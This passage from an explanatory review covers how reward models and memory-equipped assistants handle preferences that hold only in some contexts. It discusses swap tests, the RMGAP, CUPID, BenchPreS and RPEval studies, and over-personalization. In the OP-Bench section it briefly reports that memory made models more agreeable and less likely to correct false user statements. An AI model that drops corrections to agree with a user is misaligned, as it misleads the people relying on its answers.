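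The failure can occur even when the correlation is imperfect. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks, including some in which a misleading rule held in 90% of training cases. For example, the door the agent had to reach was usually in the upper wall. Models trained the standard way often learned the misleading rule. Choosing the most informative comparisons and sorting them into a full ranking raised the average reward on most tasks. However, the researchers ran each task only five times and described the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

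Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, found similar effects in reward models for text. They scored answers with a weight of three quarters on following instructions and one quarter on truthfulness, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy barely changed on similar new data, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where the two qualities were negatively correlated. The full dataset they drew on has a correlation of 0.63, so developers who use it unaltered are well within this range.

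They then gave reward models the condition itself, which was the standard the judge had applied, using the relabelled helpfulness and harmlessness data from Siththaranjan and colleagues. They varied how often that standard matched the type of prompt. When it always matched in training, all three model designs scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. The training data for those models included harmlessness judgements only on prompts that invited harm, so it had no examples of how the same standard applies to an ordinary request.

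An assistant could fail in the same way if its records listed the purpose of each trip but every business trip was transatlantic and every private trip domestic. It could not tell whether the traveller prefers Delta for business or for long flights, so it would have to guess which airline to book for the first domestic business trip. In all three designs, accuracy on mismatched cases improved as the training data included more of them. Separating the part of the network that reads the text from the part that applies the standard helped further, as did training the first part to discard clues about the type of prompt. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider the benefit of such changes limited, and recommend that developers deliberately vary the relevant features when they collect the data.

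## Whether reward models use a condition they are told

Suppose the developer has varied the relevant features, and the reward model receives the purpose of each trip as well as the tickets. The traveller prefers JetBlue on private trips and Delta on business trips. A researcher can check whether the model uses the purpose by having it score the same two tickets twice, changing only the purpose. JetBlue should score higher on the private trip and Delta on the business trip.

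A model that ignores the purpose gives each ticket the same score both times, so it gets one comparison right and one wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, however well it judges tickets in general. A model that always swaps the ranking correctly scores 100%, and one that swaps it correctly in half the pairs and leaves it unchanged in the rest scores 75%.

Most tests of reward models don't work this way, and a high score on them can be misleading. Pitis and colleagues tried one called Preference Bench, where each comparison comes with a written standard for judging the answers. The model Prometheus-2 picked the right answer 95.0% of the time without the standard and 95.1% with it. The better answer was usually clear without the standard, so the test couldn't show whether the model had used it.

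### Guessing the condition and applying it

Pitis and colleagues separate two mistakes that a reward model can make. It can assume the wrong context, or it can judge the responses badly in the right one. Let the gap be the difference in value between two responses, c the real context, and ĉ the context the model assumes. Then

|true gap − model's gap| ≤ |true gap in c − model's gap in c| + |model's gap in c − model's gap in ĉ|

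The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it knew the context. The second is the error from assuming the wrong context.

Suppose the traveller is on a business trip, where JetBlue is worth 3 points less than Delta, a gap of −3. If the model scored the airlines for a business trip, it would put the gap at −1. Instead it scores them for a private trip and puts the gap at +2. Its total error is 5 points, of which 2 come from misjudging business trips and 3 from using the wrong purpose. In other cases the two errors partly cancel, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the total error.

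The inequality holds for any model, so it doesn't prove that splitting the problem makes it easier. Whether it does depends on how the developer describes contexts. The description "this user wants response A" would make the judging trivial, but working out that description would be as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues hope for something in between, such as a short description that settles many comparisons. If the user states the context, the second term disappears, and a swap test measures how well the model judges responses given that context.

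### The first preference-reversal dataset

Their dataset for this test, Reasonable Preference Reversal, is inspired by Sen's non-basic judgements. It has over 20,000 samples, each with a prompt, a context and a preferred answer. Every sample is paired with another in which a different context reverses the preference. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the effect on the pizza business. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second for a student preparing for a business competition.

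The context is either a criterion, which names the feature that matters, such as "considers the economic impact", or a scenario, which describes the person's situation and leaves the model to work out what they need. The table gives accuracy on both forms, and on Multifaceted Bench, another dataset where the answer depends on the context. Without the context, all the models in the table scored between 49% and 53%.

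| Model | Criterion stated | Scenario described | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), without instruction training | 67.9% | 63.4% | 56.6% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral RM after training on reversed pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

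The models clearly use the context, but not always. If UltraRM never swapped a ranking the wrong way, its 87.6% score would mean that it left the ranking unchanged in about a quarter of the pairs. On the same assumption, the share is almost half with scenarios. People who checked 100 samples of each kind agreed with the labels 97% and 95% of the time, so unclear questions explain little of the shortfall.

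Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral RM further on about 34,000 comparisons, including many reversed pairs, and called the result a context-aware reward model. It scored 98.5% and 96.2% on new prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo had written those prompts and their answers by the same procedure as the training data. On Multifaceted Bench, which the model had not trained on, it scored 78.7%, almost 11 points higher than before the extra training. Part of the remaining gap may come from the benchmark, which was not designed for comparisons of this kind.

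### Instructions to prefer nonsense or bad answers

Pitis and colleagues also added two odd instructions to ordinary comparisons. One said that the user was playing a game of nonsense and that the ratings should be random. A model that complied would score about 50%. The other asked for bad examples and told the model to give poor responses higher ratings, which should turn a score of 90% into about 10%. These are the results on Preference Bench:

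| Model | No added instruction | "Nonsense" | "Bad examples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral RM after training on reversed pairs | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

Several models mostly kept their usual ranking when the user asked for nonsense. Llama 3 Instruct (8B) hardly reacted to the request for bad examples, although it scored 85.0% when the context was an ordinary criterion. These models seem to use a condition more readily when it names a good quality, such as a formal tone, than when it calls for an answer they would normally score low.

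Even the context-aware model complied only partly. On real user conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, the request for bad examples lowered its score from 77.2% to 51.8%, while full compliance would have lowered it to about 23%. The nonsense test is harder to interpret because its instruction combines a request for nonsensical answers with a request for random ratings. A model that consistently scored the less sensible answer higher would satisfy only the first request.

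### One profile for many prompts

A traveller won't restate their tastes before every booking, so an assistant may have to rely on a single description of those tastes. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test comparisons as each user would. Given the right profile, the context-aware model matched 80.3% of the labels. Without a profile, it matched 52.8% on average, but only 31.3% for one user whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults.

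GPT-4 Turbo then wrote each profile from some of the user's choices. The model matched 63.7% of the labels with a profile based on two choices and 76.2% with one based on 32. Having to infer the profile therefore lowered agreement by about four points even with 32 choices. This loss is the second kind of error in the bound. Profiles of real users would probably be harder to infer, because here GPT-4 Turbo also made the choices.

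### Four answers, each best for a different prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a larger swap test with more recent models. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same request, written in clearly different styles that vary in formality, length, technical difficulty, objectivity and structure. A language model read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a user for whom that answer would be best. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, very formal answer fits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one fits a prompt asking for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

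Each answer is the best under one prompt and worse under the other three. A model that ignored the prompts would therefore score 50% on pairs and pick the best of the four answers 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including language models prompted to act as judges. The table shows two of the best and a smaller judge.

| Model | Correct in pairs | Picks the best of four | Same ranking after rewording |
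|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to rank all four | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |

By the same arithmetic, 70% means right swaps outnumbered wrong ones by only about 40% of the pairs. The prompts affected the rankings, but the best models still picked a wrong answer from four options about half the time.

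For the last column, Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the order of all four answers stayed the same. The large judge kept the same order in only 16% of cases, although it was as accurate as the trained reward model. An assistant built on this judge might book a different flight when the traveller says "work trip" instead of "business trip". High consistency does not prove quality, since a model that ignored every prompt would have a perfect score.

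The scores are lower than those in the earlier dataset, probably in part because the prompts in RMGAP often imply what the user wants without listing it. The difference between criteria and scenarios in the earlier results is consistent with this explanation. Zhou and Li also found that the trained reward models did worst on mathematics and coding, where the best got 65.85% of pairs right. All the answers in those categories were correct, and style can vary less in a derivation than in a chat. The language models acting as judges generally did worst on writing tasks, where the answers were longest.

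RMGAP covers style preferences in English, and language models wrote the prompts and answers. A real person's request for a legal definition may give fewer clues about the preferred style than a prompt written to single out one of four answers. Two answers may also suit some prompts about equally well, so a perfect score may not be possible. Nearly all the models tested were open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the two much larger judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, are no longer among the strongest models. The results therefore describe widely used open reward models better than the private ones that leading developers train.

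### Why a model can ignore the prompt

A training set seldom includes the same two responses under two different prompts. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can then reduce its training loss by learning which responses people chose, without considering the prompts. If the records include each pair of tickets only once, the model can fit the traveller's choice equally well by giving the 9:40 JetBlue flight a high score regardless of the trip's purpose or by learning a rule about that purpose.

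Mao and colleagues tested whether the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B uses the prompt when it scores responses. For each pair of responses from its training data, they replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The gap between the two responses' scores still centred on its original value.

The model may still have detected the change. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose two answers about Paris hotels score 5 and 3, and both lose 4 points when the prompt is about car repair. The model has detected the wrong topic, but the gap is still 2. A low score for off-topic answers is therefore not evidence that a model would pass a swap test, which requires the gap to change sign.

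Reward models for mathematics behave in a similar way. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a reward model pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Its picks were right 66.5% of the time on average across four benchmarks, and 66.1% of the time when they deleted the question. But changing the numbers in the question shifted the model's scores considerably, so it did compare the question with the solution when it had both.

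Deleting the question may have made so little difference because a worked solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to check it. But a ticket doesn't show whether the trip is for business, so a model that has learned to judge responses alone can't infer that condition from the ticket.

### Separating the two parts of a reward

Mao and colleagues split a reward into two parts:

r(prompt, response) = prompt-related reward(prompt, response) + prompt-free reward(response)

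The prompt-free reward is the same under every prompt. For any two responses, the prompt-free gap is the number that, when subtracted from the model's reward gap under each prompt that could have led to them, makes the average probability of preferring the first response one half.

For example, suppose private and business trips are equally likely, and a model scores JetBlue above Delta by 3 points on private trips and by 1 point on business trips. The prompt-free gap is 2, because subtracting 2 leaves gaps of +1 and −1, which give probabilities of 73% and 27%, averaging 50%. The trip's purpose changes the size of the gap but not which airline scores higher. If the gaps were +2 and −2 instead, the prompt-free gap would be zero and the ranking would swap. A model can therefore be sensitive to a condition and still fail the swap test, because its prompt-free gap is larger than the condition's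 effect.

To keep the prompt-free part small, Mao and colleagues train first on comparisons with small prompt-free gaps and leave the others for later. They tried this on a public dataset to which they had added reversed examples. Each reversed example added a length request to the original prompt and made the rejected answer the preferred one. The request was for the shortest possible response if people had originally chosen the longer answer, and for the longest possible response if they had chosen the shorter one.

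Ordinary training produced a strong preference, independent of the prompt, for the answers that people had originally rejected, even though a model that learned the condition could have fitted both the original and the reversed examples. The model averaged 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on the original examples alone. The new method raised the average to 51.6%.

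That recovery doesn't show that the model had learned to follow requests about length. The method favoured the original examples over the reversed ones, so it may have helped mainly by reducing the influence of the reversed examples, and RewardBench doesn't reverse preferences. In a larger experiment with 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the method raised the RewardBench average of an 8-billion-parameter model from 72% to 82%. This is a substantial gain in general accuracy, but it's also only indirect evidence about whether the model uses conditions. Mao and colleagues also note that a real reward may not be the sum of two separate parts.

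Training on reversed pairs worked much better for Pitis and colleagues than for Mao and colleagues. Pitis and colleagues started from a trained reward model with 7 billion parameters, while Mao and colleagues used a language model with 1 billion. The contexts in the Pitis experiment also described thousands of different needs, whereas every reversed example in the Mao experiment used one of two fixed sentences about length. Either difference could explain the results, and nobody has tested them separately.

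### Writing the criteria before scoring

A reward model could also list the criteria that matter for a request before it scores the answers. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model that first writes criteria for the user's query, such as depth of explanation or logical flow, then scores each answer on every criterion and adds up the weighted scores. If a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on Europe, the criteria might include depth of argument, so that a neat list of bullet points doesn't win just because people often liked lists in the training data.

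Gupta and colleagues support the approach with a theorem about fixed rubrics. For any finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them, so the best prediction from that list is a constant. For example, a booking rubric with only airline, fare and stops would fail completely for a traveller who cared only about sleeping before a meeting, if sleep were uncorrelated with those three features. But the theorem doesn't show that real users have such a reward, or that a language model will write the right criteria for a new query.

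CARMO lets a developer inspect the guess about context from the earlier bound. The developer can read the criteria and see that price is missing, which a single score wouldn't reveal. However, if the traveller doesn't mention the purpose of the trip, the model writing the criteria has to assume one, and the scores will reflect that assumption even if it is wrong.

CARMO improved on earlier prompted judges by 2.1% on RewardBench. Gupta and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate both steps. RewardBench and their other benchmarks are general, so the gains could come from better judgement overall. A swap test would present the same medical question once as a doctor's and once as a patient's, then check whether the criteria change and whether the ranking changes with them.

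### Histories and examples instead of stated conditions

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each user's question came with one answer that met that user's personal criteria and one that did not. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, although those that met the criteria scored somewhat higher. The best result was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle.

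This figure measures something different from RMGAP's 70%, so the two aren't directly comparable, although this one looks better. Ma and colleagues withheld the user's profile in their main test, so the models had no condition to use. The models scored above 50% because some personal criteria overlap with what most people want. The test also didn't pair each question with another in which the other answer was right.

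In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues added the user's profile to the prompt, with up to ten of the user's past questions and their background. This lowered the reward models' accuracy. They then trained another model to turn the profile into a list of likely criteria. Giving the reward models this list recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score. As in the comparison of criteria with scenarios, the reward models did better when they did not have to work out for themselves what the user wanted.

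A reward model that is given a user's past choices may still make little use of which answers the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that read a user's earlier comparisons before judging a new pair. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those earlier comparisons, so that they described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct changed.

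The models did use the examples, since including them raised one model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models picked up clues from the content, such as what the user had asked about, without connecting each answer to its label. Similarly, an assistant could learn from a traveller's history that they often compare JetBlue with Delta, but miss which one they chose. Some predictions should stay the same after the reversal, because a few answers are better for almost anyone, but probably not 86% of them.

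Different training can make a model follow the labels. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained reward models with one to 16 example comparisons in the prompt. The models give a preference and a measure of confidence, which training holds down when there are few examples. In a test on moral dilemmas, the researchers reversed a varying share of the examples, and the models' choices tracked that share more closely than the choices of a language model acting as a judge. More examples also raised accuracy on RM-Bench, another general test, from 60.5% to 70.8%.

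## Whether assistants limit remembered preferences to where they apply

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. A common method is to paste the saved notes in front of each new request. The language model's input then includes "prefers JetBlue" whether the user is planning a holiday, a work trip or a birthday dinner, and the model has to infer each time whether the note is relevant.

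Researchers call it over-personalization when an assistant applies a remembered preference that the situation rules out. Older memory tests mostly missed this because they checked whether an assistant remembered and followed a preference, but not whether it could ignore one that didn't apply.

### Finding the preference that fits

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer from past conversations when a preference applies. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, but on computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The researcher never states this rule, so the assistant can learn it only from the researcher's feedback on earlier drafts.

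Each of the 756 test items has eight past conversations and a new request. The request mentions the relevant person, place or tool, which also came up in at least one past conversation. In a third of the items, another conversation shows the opposite preference in a different context. In another third, the user used to have the opposite preference in the same context.

The model has to state the preference that applies to the new request. GPT-4o split both this statement and the true preference into separate points and compared the two sets. Precision is the share of the model's points that match the true preference, and recall is the share of the true preference's points that the model covered. The table shows five of the ten models, first with all eight conversations and then with only the relevant ones.

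| Model | Precision, all | Recall, all | Precision, relevant only | Recall, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40% | 64% | 63% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 60% | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 52% | 57% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 31% | 47% | 60% |

No model reached 50% precision or 65% recall when given all the conversations. Removing the irrelevant ones raised a combined score of precision and recall by roughly 20 to 30 points for most models, so much of the difficulty was in identifying the relevant conversations. The researchers inspected 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% of the errors were preferences taken from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the request.

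DeepSeek-R1's replies scored 9.7 out of 10 for satisfying the user's true preference when the researchers told it the preference, compared with 7.7 when it had to infer the preference from the history.

Most models did best on the items where the preference had changed, apparently because they favoured recent conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones there. If a traveller took three holidays on JetBlue and then booked a work trip, the same bias would lead a model to apply the holiday preference. Summarizing each conversation first, as many memory systems do, helped the weaker models but hardly helped the strongest. The gain was mostly in recall, so the summaries preserved more preferences without making it clearer which one applied.

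Language models generated the users and their conversations, and each conversation depended on only one contextual factor. Real histories are messier. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, but a better model would still need to find the evidence in the history, because the preferences were deliberately too personal to guess from common sense.

### Jokes in letters to the tax office

Some conditions on preferences are common knowledge. A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat doesn't want them in a letter to a court clerk. In March 2026, *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues) tested ten models on conditions of this kind.

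The researchers invented ten users, each with about 152 remembered facts, including five preferences about things like tone, formatting, emojis and nicknames. Each model wrote messages on behalf of these users for 39 formal tasks, such as resolving a tax discrepancy or applying for a bank loan. Three annotators judged whether each preference suited each task, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. On average, about two of a user's five preferences suited a given message. DeepSeek-R1 then checked which preferences appeared in the messages, and agreed with a human checker 89% of the time.

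The table shows how often four of the models applied preferences that fitted the task and preferences that didn't. The last two columns give the results after the researchers added an instruction to be selective.

| Model | Fitting, applied | Unfitting, applied | Fitting, with instruction | Unfitting, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 85% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 85% | 41% |
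| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 87% | 22% |

Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro applied nearly every remembered preference. In one failure the researchers reproduce, a loan application addresses the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models listed every preference correctly when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain these results.

A low rate of misuse can come from applying fewer preferences overall rather than from good judgement. Mistral 7B applied only 38% of the preferences that didn't fit the situation, the lowest rate of any model, but it also applied only half of those that did. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap between the two rates, at 46 percentage points. Turning on explicit reasoning in two other model families raised both rates, so those models followed preferences more often without becoming more selective.

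Yoon and colleagues conclude that current models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules", but the effect of a two-sentence instruction suggests that this is too strong. The instruction told the model to include only preferences appropriate for the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms. Gemini's misuse of preferences fell from 86% to 13%, while its use of fitting preferences fell by only four points. The instruction didn't specify which preferences were inappropriate, so Gemini must already have been able to identify most of them.

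The original prompt included the wording that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", which may have led Gemini to use them all. Some of the misuse is probably due to how developers introduce the memories, which is easy to change. But even with the instruction, GPT-5.2 misapplied 22% of the preferences that didn't apply and DeepSeek V3.2 misapplied 41%, so a prompt alone is not a reliable fix.

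All the messages in this test were formal, so a model could do well by learning never to joke in letters. A stricter test would use the same preference in two situations, one where it applies and one where it doesn't, like the swap tests for reward models. *PairPref* (September 2026) does this with 1,227 pairs of situations and 45 preferences. The eight models tested applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and gave appropriate answers to both in only 4% to 18%. The pattern persisted under different prompts, so the instruction that worked well for Gemini's letters may help less with everyday requests.

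### What a memory adds to unrelated questions

Memory can also worsen answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user's tastes. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked six models 1,700 questions designed to reveal irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement and repetition. Adding a memory system lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%.

Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a model without a memory has no notes to misuse. But the models also became less likely to correct the user. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements fell from 81 out of 100 without a memory to between 38 and 45 with one. The memory systems often retrieved notes even when none was relevant, and the models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. The most effective fixes also tended to lower scores on a separate test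 of remembering users correctly.

### Using the request as a clue

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026), which introduced a test called RPEval, gives the example of a user who loves music with a strong beat and asks for something to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves the note about music because it seems related, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

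In the simplest version of the test, a model sees one request and one preference, and chooses whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer alongside general suggestions, or dominate it. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose "ignore" 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. Random guessing would score 33%, so most of the models leaned towards using the preference. When a request came with several preferences, people classified all of them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 2% to 6% for the models.

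Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the evidence for this is mixed. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four models, was the best at leaving irrelevant preferences out of written answers but the worst at choosing "ignore" in the multiple-choice test.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the user's wording as evidence, much as the flight-booking model of Lin and colleagues does. If the user had wanted a strong beat, they would probably have asked for it. For a request q and remembered preferences m, the probability of an intention i is

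P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The first term on the right is the chance that a user with this intention would phrase the request this way, and the second is the prior.

Suppose an assistant has the note "prefers JetBlue" and the traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Boston. The traveller may want the assistant to ignore the note, to mention JetBlue alongside other airlines, or to show only JetBlue. Say these intentions have prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the chances that a traveller with each intention would use this wording are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02, which add up to 0.30. The assistant should therefore be 0.18/0.30, or 60%, confident that the traveller wants it to ignore the note.

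RP-Reasoner ranks the possible intentions in two ways instead of calculating these probabilities. First, it prompts a language model to write the ideal phrasing of the user's request for each intention, and ranks the intentions by how close the real request comes. It then ranks them by how plausible they are for a user with these preferences. It adds the two ranks, picks the intention with the lowest total, and writes an answer to match.

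Ranks are easier to get from a language model than probabilities, but they lose information. In the Boston example, "ignore" ranks first on wording and second on plausibility, while "mention JetBlue" ranks second on wording and first on plausibility. Each option's ranks add up to three, so RP-Reasoner would choose between them at random, even though the probabilities favour ignoring the note by almost two to one.

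The method still raised correct "ignore" choices in the multiple-choice test from 26% to 70% for GPT-4.1 and from 6% to 50% for GPT-5, compared with a standard prompt. In written answers, GPT-5's success at ignoring irrelevant preferences rose from 7% to 72%. But when a request came with several preferences, GPT-5 handled all of them correctly in only a quarter of its written answers, even with the method. The method also takes about twice as much computation as prompting the model to reason step by step.

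RP-Reasoner also fixed about 80% of a set of failures from a large commercial assistant. Because the set contained only failures, this figure doesn't measure how often the method would spoil a good answer. That risk is real, since Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on preferences that should support the answer fell from 74% to 52%.

### Judging correctly but writing as if every preference applied

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, September 2026) reports that models can often recognize irrelevant preferences until they also have to write an answer. The RPEval results, by contrast, suggest that models can't recognize them.

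Researchers tested four open-weight models on BenchPreS and on an English translation of part of RPEval. In one condition, the models only labelled each preference "apply" or "suppress", and Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences that didn't fit the formal letters. In another condition, Gemma-4-31B wrote the letters, and GPT-5.4 rated how strongly those preferences showed in them. The average rating was 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

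The four models also correctly labelled 74% to 81% of the irrelevant preferences in RPEval when the notes stated them outright, far more than the 6% to 38% in the earlier study. These models were newer and chose between two labels instead of three. Jang and colleagues' prompt also told the model it was an expert at judging whether preferences apply, while Feng and colleagues' prompt told it that it was a personalized assistant. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, so the claim that models can judge whether a preference applies is true only for some ways of asking.

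#### Checking whether the knowledge survives

A model that is about to write may no longer represent which preferences fit. Jang and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. They trained each probe on activity from the labelling task, then applied it to activity recorded when the model had instructions to write.

In the middle and later layers, the probes scored a randomly chosen fitting preference above a randomly chosen unfitting one 80% to 100% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did so about half the time, as expected by chance. Information about which preferences fit was therefore still present when the model was about to write. This doesn't show that the model used that information, and the probes' confidence did not consistently predict whether the model would handle a preference correctly.

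The researchers next asked the models to label the preferences and then write the answer, all in one response. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the answer followed a wrong label more often than it contradicted a right one. The labels were usually less accurate than when the models only had to label. On the formal letters, Ministral-3-8B's accuracy in labelling unfitting preferences fell from 84% to 19% when it also had to write the letter.

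More thinking didn't solve the problem. GPT-OSS-20B let through about as many unfitting preferences with a high reasoning budget as with a low one.

#### The decision score

A model that labels more unfitting preferences "apply" may have lost the ability to tell them apart, or it may have become readier to say "apply" to everything. To separate these explanations, Jang and colleagues borrowed a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise. Just before the model gives each label, they read off

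decision score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

A score of zero means that the two labels are equally likely, and the model chooses "apply" when the score is positive.

Suppose a user likes bold headings, emojis and jokes, and asks for a letter to a tax officer. With illustrative numbers, the scores might be:

| Preference | Fits the letter? | Score when only judging | Score when also asked to write | Score after subtracting 3 |
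|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold headings | Yes | +2 | +5 | +2 |
| Emojis | No | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Jokes | No | −2 | +1 | −2 |

When the model only has to judge, it applies the preference about headings and suppresses the other two. When it is asked to write, every score rises by 3, so it applies all three. The preference about headings still scores highest and the one about jokes lowest, so the model distinguishes the preferences as well as before but is more inclined to apply each of them.

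The experiment compared three prompts. The first asked only for labels, the second for labels and then a personalized answer, and the third for labels and then the fixed phrase "Task completed." The third prompt tested whether any second step would have the same effect as a personalized answer. The researchers measured the scores before the model wrote anything beyond the labels, so only the instruction to answer could have changed them.

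The shift is the average of the mean rise in score for fitting preferences and the mean rise for unfitting ones. Asking for an answer produced a shift towards "apply" in all 12 combinations, ranging from 0.3 to 5.2. The fixed phrase produced shifts between −1.1 and 0.2. For these results, the earlier labels in each list were also held at their correct values, so one wrong label could not have caused the next.

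The scores separated fitting from unfitting preferences about as well as before. In 11 of the 12 combinations, any loss was within the noise margin the researchers had set in advance, and in the twelfth it was just outside. The evidence therefore favours a bias over a loss of ability as the explanation, at least in these models.

#### Subtracting the bias

If the shift causes the errors, removing it should reduce them. The researchers estimated a constant shift for each model and dataset from a fifth of the items, then subtracted it from the decision score before the model chose each label. On the formal letters, the share of unfitting preferences labelled correctly rose from 15% to 71% for Ministral-3-8B, from 62% to 85% for Ministral-3-14B, from 80% to 92% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 86% to 95% for Gemma.

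The constant helped less on RPEval's explicitly stated preferences. The leakage rating fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and not at all for Gemma, which still mislabelled a quarter of the irrelevant preferences. Gemma also had the smallest shift on this test, so the constant had little bias to remove. A constant can't correct a model that scores an irrelevant preference above a relevant one.

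Subtracting a constant requires access to the model's internal scores, which users of commercial models often lack. A simpler approach is to have the model label the preferences in a separate prompt, then give it those labels when it writes. The table shows the leakage ratings for the formal letters; lower ratings are better.

| Model | Only writes | Labels and writes in one prompt | Labels in a separate prompt first |
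|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The separate prompt kept most unsuitable preferences out of the letters, and the models still followed the suitable ones. On RPEval, however, ratings with this prompt were between 4.5 and 6.2, so a good deal of irrelevant material remained.

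### Missing knowledge or biased action

These studies describe different faults. In the formal letters, the models remembered the preference and could often detect that it didn't fit, but applied it anyway. In *CUPID*, the models often picked the wrong preference, and removing the bias towards "apply" would not help them identify which conversation to rely on.

An assistant that books a $900 JetBlue flight because it remembers that the traveller prefers JetBlue may be able to recognise that the preference doesn't apply at that price, and a separate prompt asking whether it applies might prevent the mistake. But if the traveller avoids JetBlue on work trips and the memory doesn't include that fact, the assistant will treat the preference as relevant to a work trip, however carefully it checks.

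The probes and decision scores come from open-weight models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't establish that larger commercial models have the same bias. The large effect of the selectivity instruction on Gemini 3 Pro is consistent with their having it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), which covered 16 systems and 1,000 preferences, also found that systems often did well when tested on what they knew about a user but poorly when they had to act on it. The users were invented, however, and language models judged the answers.

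In most of these tests, researchers or language models decided when a preference applied, and real users might disagree. Two newer projects use evidence from real people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users' judgements of responses that use their memories in different ways, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) builds its tests from anonymized records of people's online activity.

### When the assistant fills in a form

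As well as writing text, a booking assistant fills in the fields of a booking system, and the traveller may never see what it entered. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant notes change the settings an assistant chooses. In one scenario, the user's habit of skimming novels leads an assistant to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalogue.

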